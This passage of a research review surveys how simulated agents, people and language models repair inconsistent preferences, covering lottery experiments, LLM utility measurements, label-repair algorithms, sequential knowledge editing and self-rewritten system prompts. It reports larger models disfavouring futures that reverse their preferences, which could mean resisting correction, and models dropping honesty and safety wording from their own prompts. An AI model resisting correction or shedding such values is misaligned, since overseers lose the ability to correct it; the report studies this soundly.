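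Baumgaertner and Lassiter simulated groups of ten agents. When the agents started with different principles, they ended with close to ten different equilibria on average, though two agents who classified almost every case alike still counted as having different equilibria. Freivogel's results on identical endpoints differ less from this than they seem to, because if two agents agree 27 per cent of the time, ten agents would all agree much less often.

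Even agents who started with the same principle moved apart, and they moved further apart when they had more intuitions, because each clash with an intuition was another chance to change the principle. Agents who changed their tolerance diverged less than agents who changed the central case, partly because a fixed central case leaves only four tolerances to choose from, not counting those that exclude or include everything.

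Baumgaertner and Lassiter then looked for conditions that keep a group together. Groups usually ended with few equilibria if their members shared all of the following:

- the starting principle;
- the habits for resolving clashes;
- the ranking of features by importance;
- the number of intuitions;
- the order of the cases.

Baumgaertner and Lassiter also tried patterned intuitions, where agents were inclined to accept a case only if it had one particular feature. This helped when 2 per cent of cases came with an intuition, but made no visible difference at 10 per cent or more. They doubt that real groups meet such conditions, and suggest that people reach agreement partly by influencing one another, which neither their agents nor Freivogel's can do.

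## Experiments in which people repair their own inconsistent choices

A simulated agent makes any adjustment that raises its score, but in experiments many people see an inconsistency in their choices and decide to leave it alone. Most of these experiments come from economics and use lotteries, which are options that pay different sums with stated probabilities. They mainly test whether people who break the standard rules of rational choice think they have made a mistake, but some of the results are also relevant to long sequences of repairs.

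### Eight rounds of repair

Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, ran the longest sequence. They asked 596 Cornell students to make 37 hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The same five investment plans appeared in several formats, such as a decision tree starting at age 35 or a list of possible incomes and their chances. A student could choose different plans in different formats (a format conflict) or form a preference cycle within a single format.

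For a format conflict, the screen displayed both choices and asked whether it made sense for them to differ. For a cycle, it invited the student to rank the plans involved or tick a box to decline. Each session went through format conflicts, then cycles, then both again. Two to four weeks later, 237 students returned, made all the choices again and went through the same four stages.

These returning students resolved 46 per cent of their format conflicts and 73 per cent of their cycles. The program also asked them to reconsider some pairs of choices that already agreed, and they changed only 2 per cent of those, so being asked to reconsider can't by itself explain the revisions. The wording may have influenced them a little. Benjamin and colleagues regret writing "but in another question you chose", because the "but" suggests an error.

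| | Format conflicts, as a share of those possible | Cycles per student, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session 1 | 22.4% | 1.1 |
| End of session 1 | 11.0% | 0.1 |
| Start of session 2 | 15.1% | 0.8 |
| End of session 2 | 8.4% | 0.2 |

Between the sessions, students lost about a third of their improvement on format conflicts and about 70 per cent of their improvement on cycles. They repaired cycles most thoroughly within a session, but cycles also came back most.

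The second session only partly tests whether the revised choices held, because four-fifths of the students faced different sums of money, and Benjamin and colleagues don't report how often students repeated a revised choice without prompting. Between the two sessions, initial choices matched 68 per cent of the time and final choices 72 per cent, compared with 49 per cent for random choosing. Among students who faced the same sums both times, the figures were 72.5 and 77.7 per cent. The repairs therefore brought people slightly closer to one set of preferences, but even with identical sums, more than a fifth of final choices differed between sessions.

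Some repairs probably created new conflicts, as in the four-option example worked by hand. The program compared each format with its neighbours in a fixed series, so a student who changed a choice to match one neighbour could break the match with the other. Across the two sessions, the average student started with 9.9 format conflicts, faced another 6.8 on the second passes, and resolved 46 per cent of the total, or about 7.7. If no repair had caused a new conflict, about a fifth of the original number would have remained, but about half did. This estimate is rough, because two conflicts can share a choice. The number of conflicts still fell at every stage, which Benjamin and colleagues wouldn't expect if students had been revising at random.

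After eight stages, 34 per cent of the returning students had no format conflicts left, while 15 per cent had more than five. Benjamin and colleagues conclude that eight stages are too few for the choices to converge, and they don't know whether more stages would remove the remaining conflicts.

Some of the remaining inconsistency may be deliberate. One rule requires a student to make the same choice at a later point whether or not she gave up a safe plan to get there. Students broke it in 13.9 per cent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 per cent at the end. Across all the kinds of format conflict that students kept, 57 per cent of their explanations were that the two situations really differed, and 25 per cent were that some options were equally good.

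The two main reasons students gave for revising were that they had made a mistake at first (46 per cent of cases) and that answering all the questions had changed what they wanted (38 per cent). The second reason matters here because different questions might have led those students to want different things.

### Changing the choice or dropping the rule

An agent can also remove a conflict by giving up the principle its choice violates. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people change either the choice or the principle. They recruited 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, and paid them according to their decisions. Participants first saw pictures of six rules, including transitivity, and said for each whether they wanted it to choose for them or wanted to choose themselves. About 85 per cent wanted the rule to choose. Only about 10 per cent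 wanted the opposite rules, which Nielsen and Rehbeck included to check that people weren't accepting every rule.

The participants then made 33 choices between lotteries. Those who had adopted a rule violated it 30 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for those who had not adopted it, a difference that chance could explain. Nielsen and Rehbeck then showed participants each violation beside the rule. Participants could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do nothing.

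| Rule | Violations | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Dominance | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |

In the few remaining cases, people changed both, or changed their choices and were still inconsistent. Dominance means choosing one lottery over another when it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every sum and a better chance of reaching some. Independence means that a preference between two lotteries stays the same when each is mixed with the same third lottery.

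When people resolved a conflict, they usually kept the general rule and changed the particular choice. The pattern was weaker in an online version with 500 participants, which tested only independence. There, people changed their choices in 31 per cent of 471 violations, dropped the rule in 24 per cent and left the conflict unresolved in 40 per cent.

Participants went through their conflicts only once. Someone who had adopted both a rule and its opposite could change a choice to fit one and violate the other, and the program didn't flag this. So the experiment measures how often people make single repairs, but it can't show where a sequence of repairs would end.

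Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, changed the design and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They left out the absurd opposite rules, which may have made the sensible ones look better. In their main sample, 237 people at a laboratory in Bonn considered four rules and made 20 choices for real money. Participants reviewed all their choices under a rule together, whether or not they had broken it, and could revise each decision once.

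Herweg and colleagues call a violation a mistake if the person ended up endorsing the rule and following it, and intentional if the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. Of the violations that fitted either definition, about 70 per cent were intentional and 30 per cent were mistakes. About 16 per cent of all records, each covering one person and one rule, fitted neither of these definitions nor the description of someone who never broke the rule.

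Much of the disagreement comes from whom the researchers counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck looked only at people who had adopted a rule and then broken it. When Herweg and colleagues restricted their data in the same way, the share of transitivity violations that were intentional fell from 73 to 43 per cent. Someone whose choices form a cycle but who never wanted them to be transitive has nothing to repair by their own standards. A theory of minimal repair that treats every cycle as a fault would misdescribe that person.

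In *Who accepts Savage's axiom now?* (Humphrey and Kruse, 2024), 147 people made choices for real money and were then given arguments for the sure-thing principle, which tells people to ignore any outcome that both options share. According to Herweg and colleagues, participants often kept the choices that violated it. In *Revealing risky mistakes through revisions* (Breig and Feldman, 2024), people made 25 risky choices twice and could then revise some of them, with no explanation given. Benjamin and colleagues, citing a 2021 draft, report that a score for consistency with standard theory rose from 0.676 to 0.761, where 1 is perfect. That closes about a quarter of the gap to perfect consistency, although people could revise only some of their choices.

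### The missing test of order

None of these experimenters gave the same conflicts to different people in different orders and compared their final choices, which would show whether the order of repairs matters for people. In the Cornell experiment, students saw conflicts in the order in which they had made their initial choices. That order was partly random, but format conflicts always came before cycles.

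Some evidence suggests that people repair later conflicts less often. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's main experiment, participants left 31 per cent of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity for a given rule and 40 per cent at their last, a difference that could be chance. In a version that charged participants a dollar to choose for themselves, the figures were 33 and 65 per cent. If people tire, they will tend to repair the conflicts that come up early and leave the later ones. Their final preferences would then depend on the order of repairs even if each conflict had only one sensible repair.

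### Orderly preferences from an arbitrary number

The clearest human evidence of path dependence comes from an experiment in which people did not repair their choices. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec offered 55 business students six products, including two wines, a cordless keyboard and a cordless trackball. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a price in dollars, said whether they would pay that price for each product, and then named the most they would pay. Some of these answers led to real purchases.

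The digits had nothing to do with the products, yet students whose numbers were in the top fifth typically offered about three times as much as those in the bottom fifth. For the keyboard, the averages were $56 and $16. But nearly every student ranked the products sensibly, offering more for the keyboard than for the trackball and more for the better wine than for the ordinary one.

In another experiment, people heard an unpleasant noise and considered whether they would hypothetically listen to it again, some for 10 cents and others for 50 cents. When they named their own price, the first group asked for about 40 cents on average and the second for about 60. Both groups asked for more when the noise lasted longer. In a further experiment, people considered three such prices in rising or falling order, and the first price continued to affect their later answers.

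Two Cornell students who end with different choices may have had different tastes from the start. Social security numbers are unrelated to taste, so a price gap between groups with high and low numbers has to come from the numbers. Each person's prices are consistent with one another, so a procedure that looks for conflicts would find none and would leave the $56 and $16 prices unchanged. Consistency therefore doesn't show that a person would have reached the same preferences by another route.

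But the number changed how much people would pay for the products and hardly affected which ones they preferred. If two students both put the keyboard above the trackball, the Kendall tau distance between their rankings of the two is 0, whatever they would pay. The path dependence is in the trade-off between goods and money, and it comes from the starting point. Only the experiment with three prices varied an order, but it was the order of suggestions, and there were no conflicts to repair.

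Replications have had mixed results. Oscar Bergman and colleagues replicated the effect among Swedish students in 2010, though it was weaker among those who scored higher on a cognitive ability test. Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis reported in 2012 that it was very weak for ordinary goods and absent for lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment and found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. Konstantinos Ioannidis, Theo Offerman and Randolph Sloof found no effect in 2020 in a large sample of people who considered a visibly random price for a bottle of wine. A pooled analysis by Lunzheng Li, Maniadis and Constantine Sedikides in 2021 found that such numbers had a moderate overall effect on prices. An arbitrary first number can thus shift later valuations, but a threefold difference is unlikely.

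### Do revised choices become simpler or more alike?

Benjamin and colleagues estimated how cautious their students were about risk and how erratically they chose. From the first choices to the last, the variance of the erratic part fell by roughly 70 per cent, while average caution showed no systematic change. Students picked the riskier plan slightly more often as the stages went on. According to the estimates, most of them had favoured the riskier plans all along, so fewer errors would make their choices look more alike even if their preferences stayed the same. The estimates of how much students differed from one another are too imprecise to show whether they converged.

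Benjamin and colleagues also found no support for their expectation that students would revise toward the choices they had made in the simpler formats. But this result concerns only how simply the screen presents a question. None of these experimenters counted the separate criteria behind a person's choices before and after revision, so the experiments don't show whether the criteria themselves become simpler.

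The experiments provide the least evidence about ties and gaps, because most of the questions force a choice. The Cornell screen for cycles instructed students to put tied plans in any order and use each rank only once, so a student with a tie had to either invent a preference or decline to rank. Students declined 160 times. In 46 per cent of these cases they said they didn't know which plan they preferred, in 20 per cent that their preferences really did run in a circle, and in 15 per cent that the plans were equally good. The first explanation could reflect a preference gap or too little thought. The remaining 431 cycles became rankings without ties, but some of those rankings may hide ties that students had no way to enter.

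## Studies of AI models: consistent preferences, local consistency repair and accumulated edits

Like the Cornell students, AI language models usually cannot report a tie when researchers test their preferences. For *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of events, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 per cent. They showed pairs of events to 23 language models, which had to answer "A" or "B". They repeated each question ten times and also swapped the order of the two events, then calculated how often a model chose each event in a pair, such as 80 per cent of the time for the kayak.

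They then gave every event x an average score μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen so that this formula came as close as possible to the proportions:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) )

Φ turns a number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50 per cent and large positive numbers approaching 100 per cent. If x scores 1, y scores 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. When such scores predict choices not used in the fit, the model is choosing much as an agent with a single ranking would. The scores predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Larger models also formed fewer preference cycles, and the largest formed them in less than 1 per cent of sampled triples.

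A model that answered at random would form a cycle in 25 per cent of triples, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cyclic. A model that is indifferent among three events can therefore produce cycles without having cyclic preferences. Some of the fall in cycles may come from larger models choosing more decisively, which Mazeika and colleagues also found. Decisiveness can't explain all of the fall, though, because decisive answers that weren't based on any ranking would still form cycles in a quarter of triples.

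When some models had no clear favourite, they always answered "A", whichever event was listed first. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted this as indifference, and the scores fitted better when they counted such pairs as 50-50. But a preference gap would give the same 50-50 result, and the small-bonus test from the first section would be needed to tell the two apart.

### Newer measurements

The trend towards fewer cycles in more capable models seems to hold in newer models, but it is less clear than the first results suggested. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) compares 20 models and finds a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of cycles on questions from Quora. Models that strongly favour one answer position are more likely to form cycles. When these are excluded, the correlation for the remaining 14 models is −0.60, but the rank correlation is only −0.43, which could be due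 to chance. On work tasks from the GDPval benchmark, the correlation without such models is −0.25, which could also be due to chance.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the scoring method on seven recent models, and the scores predicted 94 per cent of the choices left out of the fit. They then had the models write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred work written for an outcome the model had ranked high over work written for an outcome it had ranked low in 51 per cent of comparisons, about what chance would give. When the prompt urged the model to do its best, the judges preferred the result 77 per cent of the time. A model's choices between events can therefore be orderly without affecting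 what it does elsewhere. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) similarly finds that models' stated preferences describe their later actions much less well than preferences inferred from their choices under uncertainty.

Consistent rankings also don't guarantee consistent amounts. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate what a person would pay for things. If a model estimates $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should estimate that the person would be indifferent between the lamp and the clock plus $10. They conclude that no single set of scores can faithfully summarise such judgments.

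Another possibility is that a model has several orderings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues that cycles can appear when researchers pool answers that come from different, individually consistent orderings. Suppose a model ranks three films abc in a third of its conversations, bca in another third and cab in the rest. Then "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a" each hold in two-thirds of conversations, so the pooled answers form a cycle, although no single conversation does. Repairing the pooled cycle by reversing "c over a" would give abc and erase the other two orderings. Pooled answers can also look like one stable ranking even when the model's answers differ between conversations.

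### Why this trend is not evidence of repair

These studies compare different models, so finding fewer cycles in a larger model doesn't show that a model repaired its own preferences. To observe repair, researchers would need to find a conflict in one model's preferences, record a change the model makes in response, and test the same model again later.

Training is a better-supported explanation. It adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, first to predict text and then to produce answers that people rate highly, and more orderly choices can be a by-product. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' scores are more alike, and suggest that this is because the models train on overlapping data. Models could end up with similar preferences without repairing inconsistencies.

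Mazeika and colleagues changed one model's preferences from outside, by training a small version of Meta's Llama model to choose as a simulated citizens' assembly would. Its agreement with the assembly rose from 73 to 91 per cent. They also asked models about futures in which the models' own preferences had flipped. Larger models disfavoured futures that reversed their strongest preferences more than smaller models did. An agent that acted on such answers would resist some repairs, but the models only answered questions about imagined futures.

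### Fixing conflicts between labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, built an algorithm that does fix conflicts one at a time. Its purpose is to train a model without human judgments. The researchers start with thousands of claims, such as "reply A is more helpful than reply B", and use the model itself to label each one true or false. Two labels conflict if, for instance, both "A is more helpful than B" and "B is more helpful than A" are true. The score of a set of labels is

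U = α × predictability − number of conflicts.

To measure predictability, the algorithm hides each label in turn, shows the model the rest, and takes the logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the hidden label. It then adds up these logarithms. The weight α starts at 50, and Wen and colleagues sometimes lower it to 20 or 30.

1. Label eight claims at random and fix any conflicts among them.
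2. Pick a claim, strongly favouring unlabelled claims that could conflict with labelled ones. A claim that already has a label can come up again.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If this creates a conflict, take one conflicting pair, try every consistent way to label the two claims, and adopt the best if it raises the score. Repeat up to a set limit.
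5. Keep the new set of labels if its score beats the old one. If it doesn't, keep it anyway with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in score and T falls as the loop goes on.

The score penalises conflicts lightly. With α at 50, raising the probability of one label from 50 to 55 per cent adds 4.8 points, while a conflict subtracts one or two. Wen and colleagues found that maximising the score alone left many conflicts, so they added step 4. Even then, a conflict stays if every way of removing it lowers the score. The algorithm also repairs one pair at a time, so a series of good local repairs need not produce the best overall repair, as in the four-option example worked by hand.

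The search can escape early mistakes because it sometimes accepts a worse set. At the first step, when T is 10, it accepts a set that scores 5 points lower 61 per cent of the time. By step 2,560, the number of claims in the largest training sets, T has fallen to about 1.1 and the chance is about 1 per cent. Because the chance never reaches zero, the search ends only when it reaches the researchers' limit on the number of steps, and further steps could still change the set.

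Wen and colleagues then trained models on the finished labels. The table gives the accuracy of the trained models on new examples.

| Task | Labels from the algorithm | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|
| Is this answer to a maths problem correct? | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Is this answer to a tricky factual question true? | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Did a man or a woman write this blog post? | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) |
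| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | 68.0% | 65.5% (human labels) |

These results depend little on whether the eight starting labels are correct. On the factual questions, Wen and colleagues found that random starting labels gave about the same average accuracy as correct ones, with slightly more variation between runs, and that eight wrong labels lowered accuracy only moderately. But when they labelled every claim at the outset, at random or with the model's first guesses, the search often got stuck in a poor solution.

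Wen and colleagues report accuracy but not how often separate runs agree on individual claims, so their experiment leaves open whether the repairs always lead to the same final judgements. Two runs that each judge about 77 per cent of maths answers correctly could disagree on up to 46 per cent of them, if they make their mistakes on different answers.

The predictability term favours simplicity, as Ngo's account of value systematization assumes. The easiest set of labels to predict is one in which every label is the same. Without the conflict rule, the algorithm almost always produced such a set when the question was which reply is better, but rarely did so on the factual questions. In this case, checking for conflicts kept the labels varied. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats the algorithm as one of several methods that favour labels with a short description under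 the original model.

Such a method can find only concepts that the model already has. Wen and colleagues invented a judge who always prefers the poem that mentions the sun, and had the algorithm label which of two poems is better. It did no better than guessing. They designed the task to be impossible, since nothing in the input indicated the judge's taste, but it shows that searching for a coherent set of judgments can't produce an unusual value on its own.

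The conflict rule for replies also covers only pairs, so it would allow "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a" to stand together. Such a cycle can't occur in this dataset, where each request has only two replies, so the algorithm has only had to repair direct contradictions.

### Many small edits to one model

Researchers also make small changes directly to a model's weights. In knowledge editing, for example, they change the model so that it completes "The president of the United States is" with a new name, while altering its other answers as little as possible. Each edit is a kind of minimal repair, but the researchers decide what needs changing instead of the model.

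One edit usually works. A long series can ruin the model, and how soon depends on the method.

- In *Beyond Memorization* (2025), which tests edits to medical facts, models that used the common retraining method LoRA had almost no accuracy left after 50 to 100 edits. Those that used the editing method AlphaEdit still performed moderately after 100.
- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, found that methods that ignore earlier edits typically break down after a few hundred. AlphaEdit, which takes earlier edits into account, lasted longer, but by 2,000 edits its success rate and the model's general language ability had both fallen sharply.
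- Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, trace the damage to a few dominant patterns in the weights that support general abilities. Their method protects those patterns, and they tested it on up to 20,000 edits.

*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that the distortion grows at least in proportion to the number of edits, because each edit also shifts the patterns that the next one relies on.

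Liu and colleagues show that the damage comes largely from how sequential editing handles earlier edits. When they applied all 10,000 edits together, the model still worked. For example, a model might have a single weight that starts at 0 and receive two requests, "make it 4" and then "make it 0". A method that uses only the latest state moves the weight halfway to each request, first to 2 and then to 1. A joint method averages the original weight and both requests (0, 4 and 0), which gives 4/3.

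| Method | "4", then "0" | "0", then "4" |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway from the latest weight | 1 | 2 |
| All requests together | 1⅓ | 1⅓ |

Liu and colleagues' method reaches the joint answer one edit at a time by keeping a running total of what it has to preserve. After one request, the total covers the original weight and that request, so the next request moves the weight only a third of the way. Whether the first request left the weight at 2 or at 0, the result is 1⅓. The full version stores sums over all the edits so far, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. The order of edits therefore makes no difference either, as long as the method measures every request against the original weights. The film user who measured each change from the latest ranking kept no such total.

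The guarantee is exact only in theory. In practice, rounding errors build up, and if the method edits several layers of the model and earlier layers affect later ones, the result can differ from the joint answer. The edits also changed answers they weren't meant to affect, and did so more than the headline results suggest. On the model Qwen3-8B, the success rate fell only from 99 per cent after 1,000 edits to 91 per cent after 10,000, and scores on general language tests barely changed. But on one of the two datasets, the edited model kept its original answers to questions the edits weren't meant to affect only 11 per cent of the time after 1,000 edits, and 9 per cent after 10,000.

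Applying edits in sequence can work better than computing them jointly. *K-Edit* (2025) first changes a fact, then adds edits about related facts to fit the new fact into its context. Adding the second group afterwards gave higher scores on multi-step reasoning questions than computing both groups at once (14.5 against 12.6 on one measure). The order is deliberate, because the later edits build on the earlier ones.

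### Tests of edit order

*Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026) applies the same edits to a model in three orders. It counts an edit as hard if it would require a large change to the original weights. The scores are for AlphaEdit.

| Order of edits | Score after 1,500 | Score after 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| As in the dataset | 81.8 | 52.9 |
| Easiest first | 82.8 | 50.3 |
| Hardest first | 54.7 | 50.8 |

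After 1,500 edits, the order makes a difference of 28 points. After 4,000, all three versions collapse to about the same level, so the order affects when the model breaks down more than whether it does. Tying the size of the edits to a fixed reference from the original model reduces the gap at 1,500 edits to under 3 points. *MuEdit* (2026) compares 50 random orders of seven editing tasks, each a group of edits, and shows that choosing the order greedily, one task at a time, comes within 0.014 of the best order on every measure.

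These scores measure how well a model performs, so two models could match on them and still differ in what they answer. Schessl (2026), in *Forgetting Is Not a Fix*, compared the edited models themselves, erasing facts from three small models in both orders and starting from a fresh copy each time. When the facts were related, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, the two final models differed by 81 to 100 per cent of the size of the edits. When the facts were unrelated, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower and the inventor of Python, they differed by 47 to 68 per cent. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) also finds that an early edit survives less well when the last edit concerns the same subject.

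When Schessl erased one model's knowledge of the Eiffel Tower and the Louvre, the order of the two edits affected how well the model recalled a fact about the Colosseum, which neither edit targeted. The model gave the correct words an average probability of about 43 per cent in one order and 0.2 per cent in the other.

Erased facts also partly returned when Schessl erased others, though the recovery was small in practical terms. In the clearest case, the probability of the right answer about the Eiffel Tower was 95 per cent before any edits, fell to about 1 in 7,400 after Schessl erased that fact, and rose to about 1 in 130 after two more erasures. The study used six facts, one edit strength and a single pair of orders for each comparison, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

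All these studies edit facts. A preference such as "comedy over arthouse" probably isn't stored as one link that an editor could change in the same way, and the damage to general language ability has no clear counterpart in a ranking of films. The difference between measuring each change from the latest state and measuring all of them from the start does apply to preferences.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

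In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models from 2024 and 2025 repeatedly revise their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, wrote a new one, tried it out in test conversations, and then either adopted it and began another round or declared that it was finished. Stroganov gave the model no goal in some runs, told it to make itself happier in others, and told it to make itself better in the rest. There were 54 runs, nine per model, and most could last up to 20 rounds.

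| Model | Runs in which the model declared itself finished | Average number of versions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 |

Whether a run stopped depended more on the model than on the goal. Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101 versions, and it still hadn't stopped. Its prompts stayed at 200 to 300 words, but about 30 per cent of the words were new in each version. Although the wording kept changing, a judge in a later blind comparison couldn't reliably tell apart the answers produced under successive GPT-4o prompts in any of 20 tests.

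When told to make itself happier, Gemini kept rejecting its current character for another, and some characters came back every four or five versions. It described itself as a weaver, then as a gardener because weaving produces something dead, then as a kind of resonance because gardening felt like a burden.

The values in the prompts were more stable than the wording, but not fixed. Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared in most runs of every model, usually from the first version. But in 22 of the 54 runs, a later version dropped the vocabulary of honesty, helpfulness, safety or acknowledging uncertainty after an earlier version had included it. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shortened its prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." The prompt no longer mentioned helpfulness or uncertainty. Stroganov didn't test whether the model also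 stopped being helpful or acknowledging uncertainty, and a trained model may stay helpful without being told to.

Runs of the same model ended with similar but not identical prompts. Stroganov measured the overlap between two final prompts by dividing the number of value terms they shared by the number that appeared in either. The average was 0.59 for two runs of the same model and 0.48 for runs of different models. A model's own character therefore narrows where it ends up only a little beyond what the values shared by all these models already do.

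A model that declares itself finished may not have settled in this report's sense, because nobody restarted the finished runs to see whether the model would leave its prompt unchanged. The models also began with nothing written down, so they had no conflicting instructions to repair, and Stroganov didn't vary the order of anything. Nobody appears to have tested the question directly by giving a model several conflicting values of its own, letting it repair the conflicts one by one in different orders, and comparing both the final values and the choices that follow from them.
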